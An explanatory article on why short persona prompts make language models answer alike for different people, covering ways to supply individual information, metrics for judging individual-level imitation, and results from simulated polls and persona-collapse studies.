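# Why short persona descriptions make different people sound alike, and how a model can be made to imitate one person

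## What it means to imitate one person

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers train it on the writing of a great many people, so it can also write in someone else's place. It can fill in a questionnaire as a retired teacher, complain as a dissatisfied customer or draft an email in the sender's style. People usually get a model to do this with a persona prompt, which describes a person and tells the model to answer or write as that person. Most persona prompts are short descriptions that give a label ("a nurse"), a few demographic facts or a list of traits, but nothing that the person ever said or did.

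Imitating one specific person is a harder standard. The output has to match that person, and it has to differ from the output for similar people as those people differ from each other. A model that produces the same believable nurse for every nurse does not meet this standard.

### How a prompt steers a model

A prompt is the text that a model receives before it writes. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) explains its effect in terms of conditional probability. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the tokens so far. The program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the step. After "Can you come", the word "home" is more likely than "bananas", but changing "come" to "eat" reverses the order. A persona prompt such as "I am a nurse" likewise makes some continuations more likely and others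 less likely, without changing the model itself.

What the prompt acts on depends on how far the developers have taken the model. In the first stage, pre-training, the model practises predicting the next piece of books, news articles, code and forum threads. The product of that stage is a base model. To predict how a forum argument continues, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out, a model has to simulate the people who are arguing, including their goals and their writing styles. A base model therefore covers many possible speakers and has no fixed one of its own. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the human text that such a model approximates as a mixture:

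*p*(*u* | *c*) = ∫ *p*(*u* | *c*, *z*) *p*(*z* | *c*) d*z*

Here *c* is the text so far, *u* is the next utterance, and *z* is the speaker, including their beliefs, desires and feelings. Each possible speaker contributes to the prediction in proportion to their probability given *c*. A short description makes some speakers very improbable but leaves many others plausible.

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers use dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" to adjust the model until the Assistant's replies are helpful, accurate and harmless. Marks and colleagues argue that this refines one of the many characters the base model can simulate. When a prompt contains nothing about a person, the model writes in that character's manner, which is its default response. According to Kang and colleagues, most simulation work gives persona descriptions to such assistants.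 This differs from giving a base model the opening lines of a person's life story, although both are called prompting.

### Where the practice came from

Simulated survey samples began in political science, with work that Argyle and colleagues published in a journal in 2023. They turned each person's answers to large US surveys into a first-person backstory for GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI had released in 2020. One backstory contains the lines "Politically, I am a strong Republican. Racially, I am white. I am male." To simulate a vote, they ended the backstory with the unfinished sentence "In 2016, I voted for" and recorded the probability GPT-3 gave each candidate's name. They called the set of artificial respondents a silicon sample.

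The totals were fairly close. For 2012, the model gave Mitt Romney an average probability of 39.1%, compared with 40.4% among the human respondents. For Donald Trump, the model's figure was too low in 2016 (43.2% compared with 47.7%) and too high in 2020 (47.2% compared with 41.2%).

These results were about groups. Argyle and colleagues wrote that their approach did not imply that a model "can simulate a specific individual". Researchers and companies now also build digital twins, which are models set up with one real person's data to answer new questions as that person would.

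### Two nurses from Ohio

Denise and Carol are two invented people. Both are 45-year-old women who live in Ohio, work as hospital nurses, hold a bachelor's degree and vote Republican. Denise wants a state law that caps the number of patients per nurse, and she has little respect for the hospital's managers. Carol thinks such a law would close small wards, and she once applied for a management job. They also write differently. When twelve-hour shifts return, Denise texts a friend: "12s again. fine. love the extra day off, ask me again at hour 11". Carol writes: "I can see the case for longer shifts, although I would like to see the error rates before I agree to them."

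Now the short description: "You are a 45-year-old woman from Ohio. You are a hospital nurse with a bachelor's degree, and you vote Republican."

The description is accurate for both Denise and Carol, so the model receives the same prompt for each and samples both texts from the same distribution. Any difference between the texts comes from random sampling and has nothing to do with the two women. A more capable model would not fix this, because the facts that separate Denise from Carol are missing from the prompt and the model has no other source for them.

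Real survey data contain many such pairs. *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions* (Hwang, Majumder and Tandon, 2023) describes two respondents who are both female, Asian and politically independent. One thinks it essential that gun owners with children at home keep all their guns unloaded, while the other thinks it important but not essential. Given only their demographics, a GPT-3 model gave the second answer for both, which was right for one of them. Demographics only partly predict opinions. Across all pairs of respondents with the same demographics, agreement on opinions was roughly 0.4 to 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

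### Three targets that people confuse

Suppose 100 people fit the nurses' description, and 60 of them favour the staffing law while 40 oppose it. A simulation could aim to reproduce the group's 60-to-40 split of answers. It could also aim to answer as the group's typical member, who favours the law, or as one particular person, such as Carol, who opposes it.

A model can succeed at one of these and fail at another. A model that always answers "in favour" describes the typical member perfectly and predicts 60 of the 100 individuals correctly, but it gets the spread badly wrong (100 to 0). A model that answers "in favour" at random 60% of the time is a better survey because it reproduces the spread, but on average it predicts only 52 individuals correctly (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Neither model contains any information about which 40 people dissent.

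Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured the gap between the typical member of a group and the individual. They built 14,000 personas from real respondents to the European Social Survey, each with 31 attributes, including age, household income and 21 ratings of personal values. They put 15 attitude questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, then compared the models' answers with the estimated typical answer for each profile and with the real person's answer. The correlations were 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer, and 0.28 and 0.26 with the real person's answer.

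The respondents' own answers correlated only 0.44 with the typical answer for their profile, so the models stayed closer to the typical answer than people do. A plain regression on the 31 attributes also achieves a correlation of roughly 0.44 when it predicts individuals. Both models predicted individuals less accurately, but the regression had thousands of human answers to learn from and the models had none. A correlation of 1 is not a realistic target, because a person's single answer to a survey question is a noisy record of what they think.

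Predicting individuals accurately can also be easy when the members of a group hardly disagree. In the 2016 data of Argyle and colleagues, GPT-3 matched the vote of 87% of respondents, but the backstories it was given included party identification. The match was 97% among strong partisans and 62% among pure independents. For pure independents in 2020, it fell to 53%, little better than chance.

Which target matters depends on the use, and a pollster needs the spread of answers. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center test, found that synthetic surveys built from digital twins estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. The polling firm Gallup says simulated responses may be useful for pre-testing questionnaires and refining hypotheses, and promises never to present them as human.

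Software developers train or test a model by having another model play the customer. These simulated users need a wide range of behaviour more than they need to match any one customer, and that range has to include the vague, stubborn and off-topic turns that Kang and colleagues find in real conversation. A writing assistant does need to imitate one person, because an email that Carol signs should sound like her, not like Denise or a generic writer. A fraudster who wants to pass for a victim's manager or relative also has to imitate that individual, so forensic linguists such as Gupta and Ishihara (2026) study the question too, in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*.

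### Why famous people are a separate case

A model asked to write like a celebrated novelist may do it strikingly well. Much of the earlier research on imitation, as Gupta and Ishihara note, used canonical authors, politicians, celebrities and fictional characters as its targets. But the model already has material on them from its training, so a prompt that gives only a famous name still draws on a large amount of information about that person.

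A model can hold far more of an author's text than any user puts into the prompt. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books by feeding in a passage and calculating how probable the exact continuation was. Most models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few popular ones almost entirely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. The researchers could extract a near-perfect copy of the whole Harry Potter novel from its opening words. These results show verbatim recall, which is not the same as imitating an author's style.

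Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, tried to measure how much the name contributes. They replaced the character's name with a placeholder throughout the prompt and left the rest of the profile in place. On a Chinese role-playing test with 77 characters, GPT-4o's average score for staying in character dropped from 2.88 to 2.79 on a five-point scale. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score dropped by 0.02, and Llama 3.1 405B's did not drop. These effects are small, but the test probably understates the advantage of fame because the names of other characters stayed in. A model could still recognize Harry Potter from a profile that lists Ron and Hermione as his friends.

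Denise has no such file. Her name in a prompt would add nothing, or bring in traces of other people called Denise. In *AI YOU Town*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) treat demographic archetypes, characters (including public figures) and real individuals as three separate problems. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested models on some 400 everyday authors of emails, blogs, forum posts and news articles, reasoning that public figures are easy to model because of the data trail they have left.

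### The ladder of information

If the prompt lacks the facts that distinguish Denise from Carol, the remedy is to supply them. There are several ways to do this, each requiring more from the person or the builder than the last.

| What the model receives | For Denise | Can it separate her from Carol? |
|---|---|---|
| A label | "A nurse" | No |
| Demographics | Age, sex, state, job, degree, party | No |
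| Trait scores | Results of a personality or values questionnaire | Only where their scores differ |
| Recorded answers or an interview | Her past survey answers, or a transcript of her talking about her life | Yes, on matters close to those on record |
| Writing samples | Messages and emails that she wrote | Yes in prose; in opinions only where she wrote about them |
| Changed weights | A model trained further on her texts or answers | In principle, with enough material |

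The first five rungs work through the prompt. When a person's record is too long to fit, or mostly irrelevant to the task, a builder can add retrieval, which searches the stored material for the pieces relevant to the question and puts them in the prompt. The last rung is fine-tuning, further training that changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. Fine-tuning can use data from one person or from many.

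The rungs are ordered by how much they demand, and a higher rung is not always the better choice. An interview like those behind the agents that Park and colleagues built in 2024 is likely to be more useful than a folder of work emails for predicting a person's vote, but the emails are likely to be more useful for drafting that person's next work email.

Comparisons between rungs also need a fair test. In *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers*, Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026) built four versions of each of 25 chief executives: one from demographics, one from speeches, interviews and news articles, one from demographics plus scores on five moral dimensions, and one from the scores and texts together. Each version answered a questionnaire on the same five dimensions. The version with demographics and scores did best. Its answers correlated at 0.60 to 0.67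 with the scores on four of the dimensions, but those scores were already in its prompt. The executives never answered the questionnaire, so the result shows that a model can follow a trait profile, not whether the profile fits the person.

A prompt's length is a poor guide to its place on the ladder. Many builders ask a language model to add hobbies, habits and opinions to a thin profile. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on simulated US elections in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*. They started with personas that contained only census facts, then let models invent progressively more of the rest. The census-only personas came closest to the real results. As the invented detail grew, the simulated electorate moved left, until the Democrats won every state in the 2024 simulation. These personas did not represent particular people, but the same caution applies to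 Denise. A page of invented biography leaves her prompt on the demographic rung because none of the added detail comes from her.

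## Measuring whether outputs differ as people do

To find out whether a method imitates Denise well, a developer has to compare the model's answers or texts with her real ones, and do the same for Carol and other people.

### Four people and three models

Suppose four people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and their answers are 2, 3, 5 and 6. Model A answers 4 for all of them. Model B answers 4, 5, 7 and 7. Model C gives the four real answers but assigns each to the wrong person.

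| | Answers | Individual-level accuracy | Correlation across people | Ratio of standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The people | 2, 3, 5, 6 | | | |
| Model A | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.75 | None | 0 |
| Model B | 4, 5, 7, 7 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Model C | 5, 6, 2, 3 | 0.50 | −0.80 | 1.00 |

Model A is the most accurate, although it contains no information about how these people differ. Model B ranks them almost perfectly but is less accurate. Model C's answers, taken together, match the group's perfectly, but it is the worst of the three at imitating individual members.

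### Distance from the person's answer

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, a set of 19 studies by a team based mostly at Columbia University, measure individual-level accuracy as one minus the average miss, divided by the length of the scale:

accuracy = 1 − (1/*N*) Σ |*m*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ| / (*max* − *min*)

Here *h*ᵢ is person *i*'s answer, *m*ᵢ is the model's answer for that person, and *N* is the number of people. Model A's answers are off by 2, 1, 1 and 2 points, an average of 1.5. The scale is 6 points long, so Model A's accuracy is 1 − 1.5/6 = 0.75. Model B's answers are off by 2, 2, 2 and 1.

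Answers near the middle tend to score well on this measure. If people used every part of a continuous scale equally often, answering at random would score 0.67 and giving the midpoint for everyone would score 0.75. Accuracy also doesn't separate being too high or too low on average from failing to capture how people differ. Model B's answers are 1.75 points too high on average, and subtracting 1.75 from each would raise its accuracy to 0.94. The builder would need some real answers to work out how much to subtract. No such correction helps Model A, because no single answer for all four people can score above 0.75.

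Glass's Δ measures this error in the average separately. It divides the gap between the model's average and the human average by the standard deviation of the human answers. Model B's average is about one standard deviation from the human average, and the averages of Models A and C match it.

Some studies define "accuracy" as the share of answers that match exactly, which suits questions whose options have no natural order. The two definitions agree on yes-or-no questions but differ on the 7-point example, where all three models score zero under exact matching.

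### Correlation across people and across questions

Correlation across people takes one question and asks whether the model gives higher answers for the people who really gave higher answers:

*r* = Σ (*m*ᵢ − *m̄*)(*h*ᵢ − *h̄*) / √[Σ (*m*ᵢ − *m̄*)² × Σ (*h*ᵢ − *h̄*)²]

The bars mark averages over people. The correlation runs from −1 (the reverse order) through 0 (no relation) to 1. Of the usual measures, it responds most to information about individuals, but it does not depend on level or scale. A model that answered 3.90, 3.95, 4.05 and 4.10 for the four people would have a correlation of 1 even though its answers for them are almost identical.

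The correlation is undefined for Model A because its answers never vary, which makes the denominator zero. Peng and colleagues count such cases as 0. Leaving them out would inflate the score of any model that often gives everyone the same answer. To average correlations over many questions, researchers usually convert each one with Fisher's *z*-transformation, *z* = artanh(*r*), take the mean, and convert the mean back.

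A second kind of correlation compares the model's answers with one person's across a set of questions. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) calls this the participant-profile correlation and reports it separately from the item-level correlation, which is computed across people. The formula is the same, but it sums over questions and uses that person's own averages.

A model's answers can correlate strongly with each person's answers even if the model doesn't distinguish between people. Say Denise answers four questions with 7, 6, 2 and 1, and Carol answers them with 6, 7, 1 and 2. A model that gives 6, 5, 3 and 2 for both women correlates 0.99 with Denise and 0.87 with Carol, because both women, like the model, give high answers to the first two questions and low answers to the last two. Subtracting each question's average from everyone's answers before calculating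 the correlation removes the effect of this shared pattern.

The same gap appears in real data. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), 1,052 US adults played five economic games for real money, choosing how much to give, send or contribute. When a model given only their demographics predicted these choices, the correlation between predicted and actual choices averaged 0.56 across each person's five choices, but only 0.04 across people within a single game. The first figure is higher mostly because some games draw larger amounts than others. A report that a digital twin "correlates at 0.6" with its original is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the correlation was calculated across one person's answers or across people.

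### Spread

The ratio of standard deviations compares how much the simulated people vary with how much the real ones do:

spread ratio = SD(*m*) / SD(*h*)

A ratio below 1 means under-dispersion. Model A scores 0 and Model B 0.82. Model C scores a perfect 1.00 because the ratio doesn't depend on who gave which answer. Noise also raises the ratio. Uniformly random answers on the 7-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, which would give a ratio of about 1.26 for these four people. A builder could therefore appear to fix under-dispersion just by making the model more erratic.

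Two sets of answers can have the same standard deviation but different shapes, with one bunched at the ends of the scale and the other peaked in the middle. The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, detects this difference by measuring how far answers would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) calculates it after rescaling every question to run from 0 to 1. Model C again gets a perfect score of 0.

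### The person's own consistency

To allow for the noise in a person's single answer, many studies ask people the same questions twice and divide:

relative accuracy = accuracy(model, first answers) / accuracy(second answers, first answers)

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered some 500 questions, report a human test-retest accuracy of 81.72%. Their digital twins scored 71.72%, or about 88% of the human figure. That sounds close to the limit, but random guessing scored 59.17%, which is already 72% of the human figure. The useful part of the scale starts at 72%. A fairer summary puts random guessing at zero:

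rescaled accuracy = (model − random) / (retest − random)

By this formula the twins covered 56% of the distance between guessing and the people's own consistency.

The denominator also depends on how long the researchers wait before asking the same questions again. People's answers match their earlier ones less after two years than after two weeks, so a longer gap makes the same model look better. For 108 of 131 items, two-week consistency in Park and colleagues' data was higher than the published reliability of the same questions over a much longer panel.

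A person's retest score is also not a strict ceiling on a model's score. If Denise answers the same question twice, both answers contain some random error. A model that always gave her typical answer would add no random error of its own, so it could match her first answer better than her second answer does.

For correlations there is a more principled adjustment, Spearman's correction for unreliability:

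*r*(corrected) = *r* / √(reliability of the people × reliability of the model)

Each reliability is the correlation between two rounds of answers from the same source. For the simulations that Park and colleagues built from interviews, the correction raises the correlation across people in the economic games from 0.11 to 0.19. The corrected figure estimates how well the model would predict error-free measurements of people, but the raw figure is a better guide to how well it will predict the next answer someone gives.

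### The baselines every test needs

A score means little until a builder knows what much simpler methods score on the same questions.

Picking a number from 1 to 7 at random would give an average accuracy of 0.65 for the four people in the example, and random answers reached 0.63 in the Columbia studies. An accuracy of 0.7 is therefore a weak result.

The empty prompt is the same question put to the same model without personal information. It shows how well the model can predict answers from general knowledge of people and the topic alone. In the Columbia studies, its correlation across people was 0.08, not zero, because some participants had seen different versions of a question and the wording affected both their answers and the model's. Correlations therefore need a baseline as much as accuracies do, since they can be slightly positive without any information about individuals.

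The demographics-only prompt shows what a model can do with group membership alone. The gain over this baseline measures what an interview or a folder of emails adds. The comparison works only if the model, the questions and the rest of the prompt stay the same. Otherwise, the gain may come from a newer model or better instructions.

Where real answers are available, another easy baseline is to give everyone the most common answer to each question. Park and colleagues found that this matched 59.3% of people's answers exactly on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey. Random guessing matched 35%, and people's own answers two weeks later matched 79.5%, so the baseline was 75% as accurate as people repeating their own answers. Park and colleagues took the most common answers from their own sample, which a builder without survey answers could not do. Taking them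 from the public 2022 survey instead gave 56.3%, on the 132 questions that the surveys shared.

### Is the twin closer to the person or to the default?

A twin can beat the baselines slightly and still be mostly the default response with small adjustments. To check for this, a builder calculates two average distances on the same questions, one from the twin to the person and one from the twin to the model's answer under an empty prompt. The twin passes if

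*D*(twin, person) < *D*(twin, default)

where *D* is the average absolute difference, divided by the length of the scale. The twins in the Columbia studies failed, with a distance of 0.252 to the person and 0.175 to the default. Replacing the default with the demographics-only answer turns the check into a test for stereotyping.

The check can fail a model that ranks people well. In the four-person example, suppose the empty prompt produces a 6. Model B's answers (4, 5, 7, 7) lie 1.25 points from that default on average and 1.75 points from the people's answers, so Model B fails. Yet it orders the people almost perfectly. Its answers are close to the default partly because both are too high. A failed check therefore shows that the model's general tendencies still strongly influence its answers, but it does not prove that the personal information had no effect. It also helps to measure how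 much each person's own answers vary when the questions are repeated, because someone who answers erratically will look distant from any twin.

### The shape of a simulated population

The measures above take one question or one person at a time. A builder who creates a thousand personas may also want to measure the group as a whole, including when the personas stand for nobody in particular and there are no matching human answers to compare. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of measures for this. Each respondent's answers serve as coordinates, so a person who fills in a 44-item personality questionnaire becomes one point in a 44-dimensional space, and a population becomes a cloud of points. The human cloud comes from the 2,058 people in the Twin-2K-500 data.

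**Coverage** is the share of the human range that the simulated people reach. Around each real person *h*ⱼ, draw a sphere that extends to that person's *k*-th nearest human neighbour, at distance *r*ₖ(*h*ⱼ). Then count the spheres that contain at least one simulated person:

coverage = (number of people *j* with dist(*h*ⱼ, nearest simulated person) ≤ *r*ₖ(*h*ⱼ)) / (number of people)

Coverage doesn't detect crowding, because one simulated person is enough to fill a sphere. Simulated people who resemble no human don't lower it either. A thin line of points can also pass through most of the spheres. In an illustration by Xiao and colleagues, a single line has a coverage of 0.89.

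**The Hopkins statistic** detects clumps. It compares two sets of distances, those from randomly placed probes to the nearest simulated person, and those from a random selection of simulated people to their own nearest neighbours:

*H* = Σ dist(probe, nearest) / [Σ dist(probe, nearest) + Σ dist(simulated person, nearest)]

If the points lie at random, the two sums are about equal and *H* is near 0.5. If the population forms a few tight clusters, each member has a very close neighbour while most probes land in empty space, so *H* approaches 1. If the points are spaced evenly, as in a grid, *H* moves towards 0. For the human points, *H* is 0.57. Because the probes cover only the region that the simulated people occupy, *H* does not show whether that region is close to the human one.

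**Local intrinsic dimension** estimates how many independent ways the members of a population differ. Along a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat sheet it multiplies the number by four, and in a solid by eight. The estimator works backwards from the distances *r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₖ to a point's nearest neighbours:

dimension = −[ (1/(*k* − 1)) Σ log(*r*ₗ / *r*ₖ) ]⁻¹, with the sum over *l* = 1 to *k* − 1

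If all personas differed only in how agreeable they were, the result would be near 1, whatever the number of questions. For the human answers it is 14.4. A model that ignores its personas can also score high, because random noise varies in many directions. One role-play model in the study had a higher dimension than the human answers and an ideal *H* of 0.50, which means its answers were evenly scattered, but its coverage was only 0.06 because almost all of them fell outside the human range.

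**The effective number of answer options** works on one question at a time. If *p*_c is the share of personas that choose option *c*, then

*E* = 1 / Σ *p*_c²

*E* is 1 when everyone chooses the same option, and equals the number of options when all are equally popular. In the example, the four people score 4, Model A scores 1 and Model B scores 2.67. *E* doesn't depend on where the options lie, so a population split evenly between 1 and 7 scores 2, the same as one split evenly between 3 and 4. It also doesn't depend on who chose what, so Model C scores 4, the same as the people.

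Another check is *R*², the share of the variation in answers that one attribute, such as political ideology, accounts for. If it is higher in the simulation than among people, the model is treating personas as members of their group. A low *R*² is harder to interpret, because it can mean either that personas differ as individuals or that the differences are noise. A further check is whether traits go together in personas as they do in people. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* calculates the correlation between each pair of traits, once among people and once among personas, and averages the absolute differences. A simulation that makes every conservative devout and every devout person stern would do badly, even if each trait varied as much as it does among people.

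### Measures for prose

Measuring whether a model writes like Denise takes different tools, mostly from forensic linguistics, because her texts are not points on a scale. Wang and colleagues gave a model five samples of an author's writing and a summary of another text by the same author, then asked it to write that text in the author's style. They compared the result with the original.

**Authorship attribution** is the task of deciding which candidate on a fixed list wrote a text. A classifier trains on genuine samples from every candidate, then receives the imitation. The score is the share of imitations for which the classifier ranks the person being imitated first or, more leniently, in its top five. With 50 candidates, guessing would put that person in the top five 10% of the time. Attribution tests whether Denise's imitation differs from Carol's, provided Carol is on the list. But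 the classifier must always pick a candidate, so it may attribute a text to Denise that sounds little like her because it sounds even less like the others.

**Authorship verification** tests whether the same person wrote two texts, without needing a list of candidates. Wang and colleagues' verifiers correctly judged 88% to 91% of pairs of human texts. But when they compared each imitation with the original, "same author" was scored as the correct answer for every pair, so a verifier that always gave that answer would have scored 100%. A sound test also includes pairs that should not match, such as an imitation of Denise and Carol's real text.

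**Distance from a style profile** makes the ingredients explicit. The researcher counts features such as word types, punctuation and sentence structure in the author's writing, and records the average of each feature and how the features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance then shows how unusual a new text would be for that author:

*D*(*x*) = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)]

Here *x* is the list of feature values for the new text, *μ* holds the author's averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes the author's usual variation. With a single feature, *D* is the number of standard deviations from the average. If Denise averages 6 words per sentence with a standard deviation of 2, a text that averages 12 has a *D* of 3 from her profile. If Carol averages 18 with a standard deviation of 6, the same text has a *D* of only 1 from hers. A bland text can lie fairly close to many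 authors at once, so the distance to the target is most informative when compared with the distances to other people. Even genuine texts sometimes fail this comparison. Between 69% and 82% of them, depending on the type of writing, lay closer to their own author's profile than to the others'.

**The share of variation between personas** deals with randomness. A model that writes three different introductions for Denise and three for Carol may produce six varied texts without having given either woman a voice. The intra-class correlation separates the two sources of variety:

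ICC = (*MS*_between − *MS*_within) / (*MS*_between + (*k* − 1) *MS*_within)

*MS*_between measures how much a feature, such as the rate of hedging words, varies from persona to persona. *MS*_within measures how much it varies among the *k* texts for one persona. An ICC of 0.5 means that the persona accounts for half of the variation. An ICC below 0.2 means that more than 80% of the variation is sampling noise. The formula doesn't use any real person's writing, so a model that consistently gave Denise the wrong voice would still score well. A model that filled in a rigid template would also score well, as Xiao and colleagues found with their most self-consistent model.

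### What topic and AI detectors can distort

Classifiers identify authors by their subjects as well as their style. A journalist who always covers oil prices is easy to identify from the subject alone. When Wang and colleagues had models write news articles from summaries alone, attribution classifiers still ranked the right journalist in the top five 84% to 88% of the time, and authorship verifiers accepted more than 93% of the articles. Neither result can reflect imitation of the journalist's style, because the models had no samples of the journalist's writing.

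For prose, this no-samples condition is the equivalent of the empty prompt. The evidence of imitation is how much the score rises when the model receives samples, not the total score. A stricter control gives the model Carol's samples and Denise's summary. If the classifier still labels the output as Denise's, it is responding to the subject matter.

AI-text detectors estimate whether a machine wrote a text, not whether it sounds like Denise. A close imitation of her with a few machine-like habits would fail, while any human stranger's writing would pass. Detectors may also detect some models' text better than others'. With five samples per author, GPTZero labelled 0.08% of GPT-4o's news articles as human and 31% of those by Google's Gemma 3, although the two models' attribution scores were much closer, at 87% and 93%. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPTZero is tuned to catch text from GPT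 models. A builder who chose a model on its GPTZero result alone could end up with the one GPTZero is worst at detecting rather than the best imitator.

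## What short descriptions produce

Short descriptions change what a model writes. A persona described as highly neurotic fills in a personality questionnaire differently from a calm one, and simulated Republicans vote differently from simulated Democrats. Models are much worse at reproducing the variety among people who fit the same description, and they often get the differences between groups wrong too.

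### Simulated polls

Polling firms can test personas directly because they already have real people's answers. Verasight, a US survey company, has run four such tests. Its *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* concludes that synthetic samples recover the overall pattern of partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions and fail on almost everything else. In the newest test, which used the strongest pipeline the company could build, the synthetic sample came close to the real approval figure for Donald Trump but missed by up to 12.8 percentage points elsewhere. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

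Morris's *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Verasight's first test, found average errors from 4 to 23 points depending on the model, and an average error of 8 points within demographic subgroups. But these errors don't show whether the personas are too alike, because a sample can be as varied as the public and still lean too far to one side.

In *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff put questions submitted by polling and market researchers to 2,000 US adults and to GPT-5.2, which answered in place of each adult from a persona written from that adult's demographics. In Verasight's data from this test, people chose some answer options that the model almost never chose. Reweighting the personas can't fix this, because hardly any of them gave those answers.

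Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) compared 18 models with a US election survey and found larger errors for rarer groups, such as Black Republicans. Changing the order of the attributes in the description also caused double-digit shifts in the results. These shifts come from how the prompt is written, since reordering the attributes doesn't change the person being described.

The Pew Research Center, which like Verasight interviews real people for a living, published a test in September 2026 that compared digital twins' answers with high-quality polls of the public. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Pew's May 2026 *Q&A* on the future of polling had already warned that AI estimates stereotype groups and understate disagreement.

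A model can produce both exaggerated differences and near-unanimity by giving every persona the majority answer of its party, which removes the disagreement within each party. Suppose 65% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans favour a policy. The simulated figures are then 100% and 0%, so a gap of 30 points becomes a gap of 100. If 65% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans say yes to another question, every persona in both parties says yes.

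### A thousand personas and eight models

Xiao and colleagues ran the most detailed test of a simulated population. They listed 26 attributes, including age, country, occupation, income, political position, hobbies, physical appearance and the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), each set to low, neutral or high. They sampled 2,000 random combinations and discarded 856 that were incomplete or impossible, such as a five-year-old accountant, but deliberately kept the unusual ones. Each prompt listed the attributes of one of the remaining 1,144 personas and told the model to think, judge and reason as that person.

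Each persona rated itself on the 44 statements of a standard Big Five questionnaire, judged 131 moral dilemmas on a five-point scale, and introduced itself three times in its own words. Four of the eight models were general-purpose assistants from the Llama and Qwen families, and the other four had extra training for role-play. The table shows the questionnaire results, with the Twin-2K-500 respondents as the human reference.

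| | Effective answer options (of 5) | Dimension | Hopkins statistic | Coverage | Fidelity to assigned traits | High–low gap (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.69 | 14.4 | 0.57 | 1.00 | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.36 | 5.3 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.98 | 7.3 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 3.02 | 5.8 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.23 | 5.1 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
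| CoSER-Llama 8B | 1.36 | 4.6 | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| CoSER-Qwen 32B | 2.35 | 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| HER 32B | 3.58 | 6.8 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 4.49 | 22.3 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

Seven of the eight models produced populations that cluster more than people do and vary in only a third to a half as many independent ways. Xiao and colleagues call this persona collapse, meaning that many different personas produce behaviour that clusters in a few patterns. The exception, MiniMax-M2-Her, scattered its personas almost entirely outside the human range. Qwen3 4B covered more of the human range than any other model, but its answers varied in only half as many independent ways as people's.

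The personas were fictional and came from several countries, while the human respondents were all American, so some mismatch is expected. Xiao and colleagues argue that a worldwide human sample would be even harder to cover. They also gave Qwen3 32B the profiles of the 2,058 real respondents. In a two-dimensional map of the answers, the real people were spread evenly, while their simulated counterparts formed separate clusters. At least for that model, then, odd, randomly assembled characters don't fully explain the clustering.

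Adding more personas did little to increase variety. Xiao and colleagues drew random subsets of 50 to 1,100 personas and recalculated the measures for each size. The human sample approached its full coverage and dimension quickly, while the simulated ones gained little and clumped more as they grew. Some persona libraries are advertised as having a billion entries. A larger library can make an average more precise, but on this evidence it mostly adds members to existing clusters.

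### Models that exaggerate the traits they follow

The last two columns of the table concern obedience. Fidelity is the rank correlation between the level of a trait in the prompt and the persona's score for that trait on the questionnaire. The high–low gap is Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average score of "high" personas − average score of "low" personas) / standard deviation within the groups

Five models had a fidelity above 0.9, and their gaps ranged from a *d* of 7.7 to 13.7. Personality differences between human groups usually have a *d* between 0.1 and 0.5, and psychologists call a *d* of 2 "huge".

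That comparison somewhat overstates how much the models exaggerate, because the human figures describe groups such as men and women, which aren't selected for personality. If a researcher sorted people by their extraversion scores and compared the top third with the bottom third, *d* would be about 4.1 on a normal distribution, simply because of how the groups were chosen. Qwen3 4B and CoSER-Llama 8B don't exaggerate by this standard, but the five models that follow their descriptions most closely exceed it by a wide margin.

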